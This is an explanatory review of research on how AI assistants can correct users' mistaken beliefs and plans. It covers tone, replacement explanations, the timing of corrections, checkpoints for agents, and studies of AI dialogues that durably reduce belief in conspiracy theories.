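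Other participants wanted more firmness. One had expected the polite chatbot to "call out" the habit of watching a screen before bed, and some who encountered verbal leakage enjoyed being held to account. Cox and colleagues suggest asking users whether they would prefer a coach or an assistant, though nobody in the experiment was given that choice. They cite work by Babel and colleagues in which people who expected an assertive machine resisted it less. The suggestion is plausible, but the users who choose a coach may be those who least need protecting from bluntness.

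Research on how machines refuse requests has mixed findings on directness. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Mott and colleagues in which participants generally preferred that robots turn down inappropriate requests in a direct and formal manner rather than an indirect and informal one. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) cites research in which blunt refusals by language models lowered users' satisfaction. People may recommend directness but dislike it when they are the ones being refused. Some of the dissatisfaction may also come from being denied help, which a correction need not involve.

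An assistant can lose some goodwill by disagreeing with users, even if it doesn't give orders or insult them. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for example, rated an objective persona lower on respect than more flattering ones. The complaints quoted here don't show how many ordinary users find assistants preachy, because they came from people whom researchers had asked to comment on a chatbot's tone and who might not have mentioned it otherwise.

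### Being clear and courteous

Most of these findings are consistent if explicitness is separated from bluntness, as Malhotra and Pearce do. Readers need to be told that something is wrong, and many won't realise it if a hedge leaves this out. Once the error is clear, a gentler or ruder tone makes little difference to factual beliefs, at least among people reading comments online. When the correction concerns a plan, people tend to resist orders and respond better to tentative suggestions. An assistant can therefore state an error plainly and be considerate in everything else it says. It might tell the student planning to revise all night that losing a night's sleep will probably make it harder to recall what she has learned, suggest stopping at midnight, and leave the choice to her.

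That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because no experiment described here tested the whole combination with an assistant. For factual corrections, the closest test is the affirming reply about pasteurised milk, which was sympathetic and also said "this isn't true". It worked no better or worse than the neutral reply, and participants did not find it more civil, so the sympathy may have been too slight for them to notice.

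The nearest test of how to object to someone's plan is an experiment by Carpenter and Pascual that Cox and colleagues describe. People made a direct request and then added that the other person was free to refuse. Listeners found this less threatening than either a direct or a polite request, and they complied more often. This keeps the message explicit and addresses the threat to freedom separately, as a considerate objection to a plan would have to. But agreeing to a stranger's request is different from giving up one's own plan, and an assistant's "it's up to you" could start to sound as automatic as its other courtesies.

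Research on machines that apologise for their own errors also provides some support. Hill and colleagues cite a study in which a robot's sympathetic response eased people's frustration, an explanation improved their understanding, and the two together worked best. An explanation alone struck people as cold. But the robot was at fault, so its sympathy could not have sounded condescending, as it might when the user has made the mistake.

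A direct test would have an assistant answer requests that contain a false premise, and vary whether it states the error outright and whether it is courteous. The length of the reply, the reasons and the position of the correction would stay the same. Participants would say what the assistant told them about the premise, rate the premise again and report any irritation. The experiment would need about 800 people, half of them reading courteous replies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of courtesy (d = 0.2). A second version using participants' real plans, such as how they intend to revise for an upcoming exam, would show whether courtesy affects what they go on to do.

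## Does it help to offer an alternative?

When an assistant tells a user she is wrong, it can also give her the true explanation, remind her that the decision is hers, or help with a corrected version of what she asked for. Psychologists have studied corrections for decades and found that including the true explanation usually makes them more effective. The evidence for the other two is thinner and comes mostly from research on requests and refusals. Any of the three can do harm if the assistant offers it instead of the correction.

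### The warehouse fire

People often go on reasoning from a claim after they have learned that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, studied it with a story about a warehouse fire that two other psychologists, Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, had used before them. In one experiment, 81 students at the University of Michigan read the story as a series of short messages:

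1. A fire breaks out in a stationery warehouse, and the fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet.
2. A police investigator reports that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders.
3. Later messages describe oily smoke, intense heat, explosions and toxic fumes.
4. The investigator sends a second message, which states that the closet had been empty.
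5. The next message either lists the warehouse's ordinary stock or reports that firefighters have found petrol-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which suggests arson.

One group of students read the correction followed by the list of stock, and another read it followed by the evidence of arson. A third group read about the paint and gas but never saw a correction. The fourth group read about the arson but not the paint and gas, because their version described the closet as empty from the start.

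The students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who did not know which group each student was in counted the answers that fitted each explanation.

| Average per student | No correction | Correction only | Correction and arson | Never read about paint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
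| Answers that fit arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct references to paint or gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

Students who had never read about the paint gave an average of 2.10 answers that fitted it, probably because the coder also counted any answer that blamed carelessness. The false claim added about 2.2 answers to this (4.32 − 2.10). The correction alone removed only 0.18 of the added answers (8%), while the correction with the arson evidence removed 1.72 (77%).

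Forgetting does not explain this, since 95% of the students who read only the correction could recall it. Of those who also read about the arson, 75% could recall the correction, yet they relied on the false claim less. The last row of the table shows that even students who read about the arson kept mentioning the paint and gas almost as often as before, so the alternative explanation made them rely less on the claim in their reasoning but did not remove it from their account of the fire.

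### Why a replacement helps

Johnson and Seifert thought that the false claim persisted because it explained so much. Without the paint and gas, a reader has no cause for the explosions and oily smoke. They tested this idea in another experiment with 61 students, in which one group read that the paint and gas were in a shop across the street. Although 80% of this group remembered what the shop sold, they gave only 1.13 answers on average that fitted paint and gas. Students who read that the materials were in the closet gave 3.88, or 3.40 if they also read the correction.

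When the researchers asked directly what caused the fire, only 13% of the 61 students blamed the paint and gas, although about 65% had mentioned them at least once as if they were involved. Similarly, a user might agree that a statement is false and still rely on it when writing an essay.

Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, describe the idea behind these results, which is that readers build a mental model of an event and would rather keep a model with a contradiction than one with a gap. A replacement for the false part lets them drop it without leaving a gap.

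A rival explanation is that people recall the false claim more easily than its correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) offers some evidence for this. One group read about the paint and gas only in the correction, so they never had a chance to build the materials into their mental model. They still mentioned the materials about as often as people who had read the claim first. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false*, object that similar rates could also mean the correction had worked. In their own experiment, with 44 French speakers, people who had read the claim and its correction drew more inferences from the paint and gas than people who had never read the claim.

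The most direct test favours the mental-model account. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, asked 435 people how they understood a news story, first after a false claim and again after its retraction. Source credibility affected people's later judgements only if they learned about it before reading each statement, and mostly by shaping how they understood the story. Some of the results did not fit this account, so memory may also play a part. Either way, an assistant has reason to offer a replacement for the false claim, which can fill the gap in a person's mental model or compete with the claim in memory.

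### What later studies found

A replacement explanation still helped in later experiments, though less dramatically than in the original. Connor Desai and Reimers ran the warehouse story online with 78 Americans, and again with 75 others who answered by dividing points among possible explanations. The correction with the arson evidence reduced reliance on the paint and gas both times, while the correction alone did so only once. The two kinds of correction did not differ significantly in either version, but each of these groups had only 20 to 25 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a medium-sized difference.

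Kan and colleagues found that offering a replacement for a false claim reduced the claim's influence in all three of their studies. Hey and colleagues note that earlier experiments often found some remaining influence even when a replacement was offered.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found similar results. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The influence that remained after a correction was small on average (r = −0.05, where 0 means no effect) and only just distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked better when they were coherent. They worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, or when the correction came after a delay. All three conditions could apply to an error our student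 learned from her textbook.

*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found an average effect of r = 0.35 for corrections in general and 0.55 for those that appealed to coherence, which is roughly what a replacement explanation does. But the effect was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had made up and only 0.14 for misinformation from the real world. The warehouse fire scenario is made up, and participants have no prior opinion about it.

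Some errors are easier to replace than others. If the student has the wrong length for the sunspot cycle, the assistant only needs to give her the right one. But if she thinks summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, telling her that the Earth is closest in early January shows that she is wrong without explaining why July is warm where she lives. The assistant also needs to explain that the Earth's axis is tilted, so her hemisphere gets more direct sunlight in summer. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias* gives the usual advice that a replacement should explain as much as the original and be about as complex. The tilt meets this standard, but a lecture on orbital mechanics would be too complex.

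Sometimes an assistant has no alternative explanation to offer. In the story Hey and colleagues used, a waterworks shuts down because of dead fish, and the report first blames a company for dumping chemicals. The retraction clears the company but doesn't explain what killed the fish. In a case like this, an assistant should say that the cause is unknown, though the correction will probably be weaker without an alternative.

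### Leaving the choice to the user

An assistant that objects to a plan can add that the user is free to ignore the objection. Cox and colleagues call this kind of reminder a freedom-restoring postscript. In Carpenter and Pascual's experiment, it made direct requests less threatening and more successful.

Reactance theory would explain this as the postscript restoring the freedom that the request had threatened. A plain request followed by "but you are free to refuse" is also easier to interpret than a polite hint like "perhaps you might consider", which leaves the listener to work out how strongly the speaker feels.

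Offering an alternative is no substitute for reminding people that they are free to choose. All three chatbots that Cox and colleagues tested offered an alternative, including the direct one, which told people to water their plants with a watering can instead of a hosepipe. Participants still found the direct chatbot more threatening than the polite one. A single alternative phrased as an order gives the user no more choice than a ban does. Because every chatbot offered an alternative, the experiment can't show whether having one helped. At least one of the polite chatbot's messages began "I respect your choice", so part of its advantage may have come from acknowledging the user's freedom.

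Postscripts work better in corrections of plans than in corrections of facts. An assistant that states the length of the solar cycle and adds "but you are free to disagree" makes an established figure sound like an opinion. The wording can also mislead when a plan is dangerous. A user who asks about taking two medicines that interact badly could take "it's up to you" to mean that either choice is reasonable. Carpenter and Pascual measured whether people agreed to a request, so their result does not show how a postscript affects someone's judgement of a risk.

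### Carrying on with the task

Most users who need a correction have asked for something else, such as search terms or a timetable, and an assistant can often provide it without the error. The nearest evidence on this kind of partial help comes from research on refusals, which has found that blunt refusals by language models lower users' satisfaction. Cox and colleagues also mention a study by Johnson and others of how people turn down a friend's request. In that study, words such as "may" and "could" made the refusal more polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again.

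These studies test refusals, so they bear on corrections only by analogy. Unlike someone whose request is refused, a person who has made a mistake can usually still get what she wanted once it is corrected. That may make a correction easier to accept than a refusal, particularly if the help comes in the same reply. But a satisfied user has not necessarily learned anything, and refusals, unlike corrections, do not usually try to change what she believes.

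The help an assistant offers can also spread or correct the error. If the assistant suggests that the student search for "hundred-year sunspot cycle", she may find pages that repeat her mistake. If it suggests "length of the solar cycle", the first result will probably correct her even if she skipped the assistant's objection. Participants in *Pushback in a Haystack* listed search terms, partly as a check that they had engaged with the response. Those lists could also show whether a response had pointed them towards the truth.

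### When the alternative hides the correction

An assistant can offer something better without saying that the original was wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* classifies phrases that introduce a better alternative as indirect pushback, which did not reliably change the beliefs of English or German readers. Because this category also includes hedges and contrasts, the study does not show how well an alternative works by itself.

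The experiments on false news reports come closer to answering this. In the warehouse story, the students who read about the arson had also read that the closet was empty, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Kan and colleagues tested corrections that offered another explanation, specifically targeted the false claim, did both, or did neither. Under certain conditions, the corrections that did both eliminated the claim's influence. On one of the two measures, people who read corrections that did neither relied on the false claim as much as people who had read no correction.

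Offering an alternative without refuting the original claim probably works worst when both could be true. A fire usually has one cause, so evidence of arson casts doubt on an earlier report that paint caused it, even if nobody mentions the paint again. But a student who believes the Sun has a hundred-year cycle and then reads about an eleven-year cycle might conclude that it has both.

Suppose that she now asks for a timetable that has her revising through the night before the exam, because she thinks that every extra hour will help her remember more. The assistant could answer in any of these ways:

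| Version | Reply |
|---|---|
| Alternative only | "Here is a timetable that covers all six chapters and finishes at midnight, so you'll feel fresher in the morning." |
| Correction only | "It isn't true that every extra hour will help you remember more. You should not revise through the night." |
| Correction with alternative | "Revising all night will probably leave you remembering less, because sleep helps your brain store what you have studied. Here is a timetable that covers all six chapters and finishes at midnight. It's your decision, and I can extend it if you prefer." |

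The reply that offers only an alternative doesn't dispute her reason for staying up. She may assume the timetable ends at midnight for her comfort and add the missing hours herself. Even if she follows the timetable, she has no reason to plan differently for the next exam.

The correction-only reply is explicit, but it gives her an order without a timetable. It also doesn't explain why more hours might not mean more learning, so she still has only her own theory.

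The longest reply states the error, explains it, gives her a timetable and leaves the decision to her. Its offer to extend the timetable is reasonable because her plan risks only a tired morning and a lower mark. If she had asked for help staying awake for three nights, the assistant should have left that offer out.

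## Should a correction come before, during or after the task?

In a single reply, an assistant should probably put the correction before the help. In a longer task, it should stop to correct the user when much of the work depends on the error. The evidence for both is indirect, because researchers have studied three kinds of timing separately and mostly outside chat. The first is whether the correction comes at the beginning or end of a reply. The second is whether an assistant that works for several minutes raises the error at the start, partway through or when it has finished. The third is whether the user sees the correction before or after judging the claim herself.

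### Position in the reply

The closest experiments on position used very short texts. *Does wording matter?* (Pillai, Brown-Schmidt and Fazio, 2021), an unpublished working paper, compared two forms of the fact-checks that the American organisation PolitiFact posts on Twitter. One put the verdict first, as in "No, this Florida school did not ditch Common Core". The other stated the whole claim and then added "False".

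The researchers had reasons to expect that either form might work better. On one theory, people store a negated sentence as the claim itself with a "false" tag, and over time they forget the tag. Opening with "no" might help them remember it. But a reader who sees the claim first may guess whether it is true, and she may remember the verdict better if it surprises her.

In the first experiment, 100 people read 16 fact-checks and then rated the truth of 32 claims, half of which the fact-checks had covered. Both forms made the ratings more accurate by about the same amount. In the later experiments, people still remembered the verdicts after a week but had begun to forget them after three weeks, at similar rates for both forms.

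Order within a sentence or two seems to make little difference. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, also cites evidence that corrections worked equally well wherever a social media platform showed them on the page, including in a "related articles" section.

A chatbot's reply differs from both cases because it is long and mostly about something else, so our student may stop reading once she has her search terms. The main reason to put the correction at the top is that she might otherwise never reach it. Doing so also avoids models' common habit of affirming a statement before disputing it. *Pushback in a Haystack* doesn't settle where the correction should go, since its readers saw only responses whose pushback or affirmation came early.

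### Before or after the user has judged the claim

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with a total of 2,683 people. Participants rated the accuracy of 36 social media headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 4. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag on a separate screen before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it immediately after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

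| When the tag appeared | Misclassified headlines a week later, compared with control | Belief in false headlines, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other | +0.04 points (could be chance) |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer | −0.08 points |
| After the rating | 25.3% fewer | −0.12 points |

The middle column counts two kinds of mistake, believing a false headline and doubting a true one. The late tag does much better there than the tag shown with the headline, but the difference was clear only for true headlines. Both tags lowered belief in false headlines, and the gap between them was small enough to be chance (p = 0.15). An assistant's correction concerns something false, so the most directly applicable finding is that only tags seen during or after reading detectably helped with false headlines.

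Brashier and colleagues think false beliefs survive correction because people store both the claim and its correction, and the correction fades faster. The failure of advance tags is evidence against another explanation, that people refuse to revise their beliefs. If that were the reason, advance tags should have worked best, because readers would have had nothing to revise. A tag shown just after a guess acts as feedback on it, and people tend to remember feedback, especially when it surprises them.

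In one sense, an assistant's correction of a false premise always comes late, since our student had read about the hundred-year cycle in her textbook before she mentioned it. But the participants had just rated the headlines, while she may never have asked herself whether the figure was right. Brashier and colleagues expect the late tag to lose some of its advantage over the simultaneous one when people scroll past headlines without assessing them. An assistant could prompt a judgement by asking her how long she thinks the cycle lasts before telling her. That would be natural in a revision quiz but tedious when she has asked for search terms.

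Later experiments mostly agree that correcting people afterwards works better than warning them beforehand:

- *Timing Matters* (2026), by Lorko, Čavojová and colleagues, covers one laboratory and three online experiments with 3,066 people, on topics that included the Russo-Ukrainian war. According to the Prague University of Economics and Business' *What Really Works Against Disinformation?*, factual corrections worked more reliably than preventive warnings, and for longer. They also made people somewhat less trusting of true statements.
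- Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, ran two experiments, with 657 and 427 people, that measured attitudes and intentions instead of belief. Corrections after exposure reduced the influence of misinformation, while corrections before it did not do so significantly.
- *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* reports online experiments in four EU countries, where corrections afterwards had a slight advantage on some measures.

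The European researchers caution that their early and late messages differed in content as well as timing, so they can't say which produced the advantage. Brashier and colleagues used the same one-word tags throughout, which makes their result a cleaner test of timing, though an assistant can give a better correction than a bare "false".

Experiments on AI advice suggest that asking for the user's judgement first has drawbacks. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with the help of an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before they accepted an AI's recommendation, including having them decide for themselves first. Taken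 together, these designs reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

These findings seem to conflict with the advantage of late tags, but the headline readers had little reason to defend a quick guess, and the tag was presented as settled fact. The radiologists had expert reasons for their diagnoses, and the AI's output was one opinion among others. A student who has guessed at a number is probably more like the headline readers, and one who has spent a month on an essay about the hundred-year cycle is probably more like the radiologists.

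### Interrupting a longer task

An AI agent carries out tasks that take many steps, such as filling an online shopping basket or editing a series of images. Most agents finish the task before the user checks anything. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked when agents should pause for the user to check their work.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but constant checking was no better, and one said, "I'd rather do it myself." When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, inspected each step until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

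The researchers turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. Each step has a probability p of being right, and the agent runs for k steps between checks. With probability p^k, all the steps are right and the user only spends time confirming them. Otherwise, she also spends time finding the mistake, fixing it and repeating work. More frequent checks add confirmation time but reduce the time lost to each mistake. The researchers work backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

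For the shopping task, Zhou and colleagues set the chance of getting each step right at 87.5%. Over eight steps, that gives a 34% chance (0.875^8) of a run without errors, so a few checks along the way should be worthwhile.

In a test of the model's schedule, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent with planted mistakes. Checks during the task cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

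Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the interruptions to a single check at the end, and 77% disagreed that they disrupted the flow of the task. People wanted more checks on important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer on ones that seemed trivial. They sometimes misjudged which tasks needed checking. Many thought the shopping task was trivial, although agents often got it wrong.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of checkpoints somewhat. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained a mistake, which is more than the model's own error rates imply, and people would have less reason to accept interruptions from a more reliable agent. Supervising the agent was also the participants' only job. Each interruption would be more disruptive to someone doing other work while the agent runs.

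Another difference is that these users were checking the agent's work, whereas a correction tells the user about her own mistake. A false premise is in place before the agent's first step, so it most resembles the early errors, where pausing saved the most time. The agent can also tell her where the problem is, so she doesn't have to look for it. But she may find being told she is wrong more annoying than being asked to check the agent's work.

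When the user does the work herself, the assistant has to choose when to interrupt. Zhou and colleagues mention systems that try to predict good moments, including assistants for programmers that offer help unasked. Their own experiment covers only work done by an agent, so it doesn't show how a programmer would respond to a correction halfway through writing a function.

### When a correction arrives late

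Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested what people think of an adviser who misses a mistake that is then caught. Their 157 participants played students choosing courses with a human adviser's help. In half of the versions, the student picked a course that the rules did not allow, and the adviser overlooked it. Then the adviser found the problem in the rule book, the adviser called on an AI that found it, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

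Participants rated how likely they would be to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7:

| Who caught the problem | No problem arose | Adviser missed it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, without AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| AI that the adviser called on | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI that monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

The adviser lost goodwill in all three versions, even though the student made the invalid choice. The loss looks smallest with automatic monitoring, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant. With about 26 people in each version, the experiment could have missed modest differences. Trust in the AI did not rise when it caught the problem, although it was right every time.

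An assistant that builds on a false premise and mentions it at the end most closely resembles the adviser working alone, who let the invalid choice through and then corrected it. The assistant may lose trust in the same way, and look as if it had only just noticed the problem. But the study had no version in which the adviser spotted the invalid course straight away, so the ratings don't show how much of the loss came from the delay and how much from there being a problem at all. Kim and colleagues measured trust, but not whether participants accepted the correction.

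### Stopping, leaving a note or reporting at the end

None of these experiments randomly assigned users to be corrected by a chat assistant either before or after it did what they asked. Without such a test, one can at least compare the drawbacks of each timing, much as Zhou and colleagues did for checkpoints.

Suppose the student asks an agent to build a revision plan for an exam on 12 June. The exam timetable in her files gives the date as 5 June, though it could be out of date. The plan has ten parts that all depend on the date, and the agent needs 30 seconds for each. It could ask her about the date before starting. It could post a note about the other date as it starts building for 12 June. Or it could build the whole plan for 12 June and report the discrepancy at the end.

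The other numbers are also invented. Reading a message and replying takes her 20 seconds. If she is wrong about the date, she has a 50% chance of seeing the note after two parts and restarting the agent. Otherwise, she finds out at the end. The table shows how many seconds it takes her to get a correct plan.

| | She is right | She is wrong | Average if wrong 1 time in 20 | Average if wrong 1 time in 2 |
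|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | 320 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Build with a note | 300 | 500 | 310 | 400 |
| Build, then report | 300 | 620 | 316 | 460 |

Stopping to ask her is better than leaving the note if the chance that she is wrong is above 10%, and better than waiting for the final report if it is above about 6%. An official timetable that contradicts her surely puts the chance above both thresholds, so the agent should ask. The thresholds are low because a question takes 20 seconds of her time, while a mistake can lose her five minutes.

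The answer changes if less of the work depends on the assumption. If the date affects only one of the ten parts, repairing the finished plan takes 50 seconds, including her reply. Stopping would then save time only if she was wrong in more than 40% of cases.

The best choice also changes if she isn't there to answer. Suppose she leaves her desk for ten minutes right after sending the request. If the agent stops to ask about the date, she comes back to a question and then waits another 320 seconds. If it builds the plan for 12 June, the plan is ready when she returns, and she waits 320 seconds only if the date is wrong. The agent would also have time to build a plan for each date. Unless computing time is expensive, asking and then sitting idle is the worst of these options.

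The table leaves out the possibility that she never reads the report. She would then have a finished plan for the wrong week and no reason to doubt it. She can hardly overlook a question she must answer before she gets the plan, which is a reason to stop and ask regardless of speed. Some steps are also hard to undo, such as booking a hotel near the exam hall. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems might need compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable people think the agent is.

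In ordinary chat, the task often takes seconds, and the assistant is usually more certain of the facts than it could be of an exam date. If it asked the student to confirm the length of the solar cycle before suggesting search terms, she would have to send another message for little benefit. The assistant can say at the top of its reply that the cycle lasts about eleven years, then give her the right search terms.

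## Can a conversation with an AI durably reduce a false belief?

A conversation of under ten minutes can weaken a false belief for at least two months, though most people still lean towards the belief afterwards. The evidence comes mainly from experiments on conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. Our student can quickly correct a wrong figure for the length of the solar cycle because little else she believes depends on it. But someone who thinks the US government staged the 11 September attacks may have read about them for years, and can answer a one-line correction with a list of supposed proofs.

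*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, Science, September 2024) tested debunking dialogues, in which an AI uses evidence to argue against a false belief that the participant has described. The researchers suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had failed because they were generic. A standard rebuttal rarely addresses the evidence that a particular believer finds convincing, but a language model can respond to whatever the person brings up.

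### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

American participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, summarized each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded people who rated their theory below 50.

The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to debate the theory with the model. The model received each person's reasons and rating and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. The other 40% talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All the conversations had three rounds, and the participants knew they were talking to an AI. They then rated the same sentence again.

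In the first study, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). Belief fell by 21% of its starting level in the debunking group and by 1% in the control group, which is where the commonly quoted reduction of about 20% comes from. Average belief in the debunking group would therefore have fallen from about 82 to about 65, between "uncertain" (50) and "probably true" (75).

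In the first study, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own, which might have led some to name one they barely believed. The second study omitted that list and blocked pasting, so that participants couldn't easily have a chatbot write their answers. The dialogue still lowered belief by 12.3 points more than the control. The effect differed little between topics and was about 11 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

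The first study's effect size, d = 1.15, is very large by the usual rule of thumb, partly because everyone in the analysis started in the upper half of the 100-point scale. With an effect of 16.8 points, that d implies a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is narrow for such a scale. A study that also included people who were unsure would have a wider spread and a smaller d for the same shift, so the change in points is the safer comparison.

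### Ten days and two months later

The researchers asked participants in the first study to rate their theory again after ten days and after two months. Average belief changed by less than one point from its level just after the conversation, so the gap between the two groups barely closed. The 95% intervals exclude a rebound of more than about three points.

About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. To check whether drop-out explained the result, the researchers repeated the analysis assuming these people had all returned to their original rating, and the effect was still 12.7 points.

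This persistence is unusual, since people in the fact-checking experiments had begun to forget the verdicts after three weeks. Costello and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because participants thought the arguments through, which tends to change beliefs more durably than responding to superficial cues such as who is speaking. A "false" tag gives people only a verdict to remember, but these participants spent an average of 8.4 minutes reading and answering arguments about their own reasons.

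### Other beliefs and intentions

The dialogue also reduced beliefs that it did not cover. Average belief in the 15 well-known theories fell by about 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

Most participants rated most of these theories as unlikely at the start, so their ratings had little room to fall. For theories that participants had believed, ratings fell 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's drop is probably regression to the mean, so the difference of about 6 points is a fairer estimate of the spillover. After two months the difference was still 5.3 points.

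In the second study, participants who had debated the AI were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, by about 0.4 on a standardised scale. They were also more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less likely to say they would join a protest supporting the theory, but few people in either group intended to. These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether anyone unfollowed an account.

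### The accuracy of the AI's arguments

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims the model made in example conversations covering the main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 as true, one as misleading and none as false, and found no political bias. If the claims were a random sample of everything the model said, the rate of false claims could still plausibly be as high as about 2%. A set of true claims can also mislead by omission, and checking each claim separately would not reveal this.

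About 1% of participants named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The dialogue did not significantly lower their belief, but the estimate is very imprecise because there were so few of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, found that an AI can also raise belief in a false theory by arguing for it.

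### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In June 2026, Science published an editorial expression of concern about the paper. Journals use these notices to alert readers to possible problems while they investigate. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had reported that they applied their screening criteria inconsistently between the manuscript and the analysis, and that a mistake in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. They told Science that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

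The manuscript gives inconsistent figures for how many people believed a conspiracy theory and entered the first study's analysis. It reports 72.2% of 1,055 people, which would be 762, but elsewhere gives the number as 774. *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the study's public data record, updated on 29 September 2026, gives corrected samples of 748 for the first study and 1,346 for the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original abstract had counted 2,190 believers.

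The updated record's description still puts the reduction at about 20% but lists no new effect sizes. Science does not appear to have published the correction by early December 2026, so the precise figures from 2024 remain provisional. The screening problem probably affects them little. The criteria concerned what people wrote and how they rated it before random assignment, so errors in applying them should have affected both groups in much the same way. Spliced rows could distort the figures more if they combined answers from different people, but readers will need the published correction to judge how much.

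Independent replications would be more reassuring than the researchers' own reanalysis. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. In his comment, he gives no effect sizes and does not say whether the experiments included a follow-up. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that a study the organisation supported also found a durable reduction in those beliefs.

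### Conspiracy theories about breaking news

GPT-4 Turbo could draw on decades of investigations and rebuttals when arguing about the 11 September attacks or the Moon landings. In the week after a shooting, an AI has far less material to use. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run soon after shootings. The first began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and the second took place about a week after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025.

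The researchers compared three groups. One debated its theory with a version of Google's Gemini for at least five rounds, another read 15 fact-checked points about the event, and the third discussed cats and dogs with the AI. This time, the analysis included people whose views GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, had labelled only "maybe" conspiratorial. In the Trump experiment, these people averaged 48.5 out of 100 on whether there had been a cover-up, so many of them were undecided.

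| Experiment | Believers | Fall in belief beyond the control group (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established theories, first study | 774 (corrected: 748) | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| Established theories, second study | 1,346 (corrected) | 12.3 | 0.79 |
| Attempt on Trump | 472 | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| Killing of Kirk | 1,042 | 7.5 | 0.37 |

The effects on breaking news were about half as large as those on established theories. Scarcer evidence may explain this, but the studies also used different models, and the breaking-news studies included less committed believers, whose belief had less room to drop. With fewer facts available, the AI in the Trump conversations relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

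The dialogue also lowered belief more than the fact sheet did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, New Atlas' article on the study's publication in PNAS, repeats Cornell University's description of the chatbot as five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet. That ratio is unstable because the fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point more than the chat about pets. If that difference had been two points, the ratio would have been about three or four.

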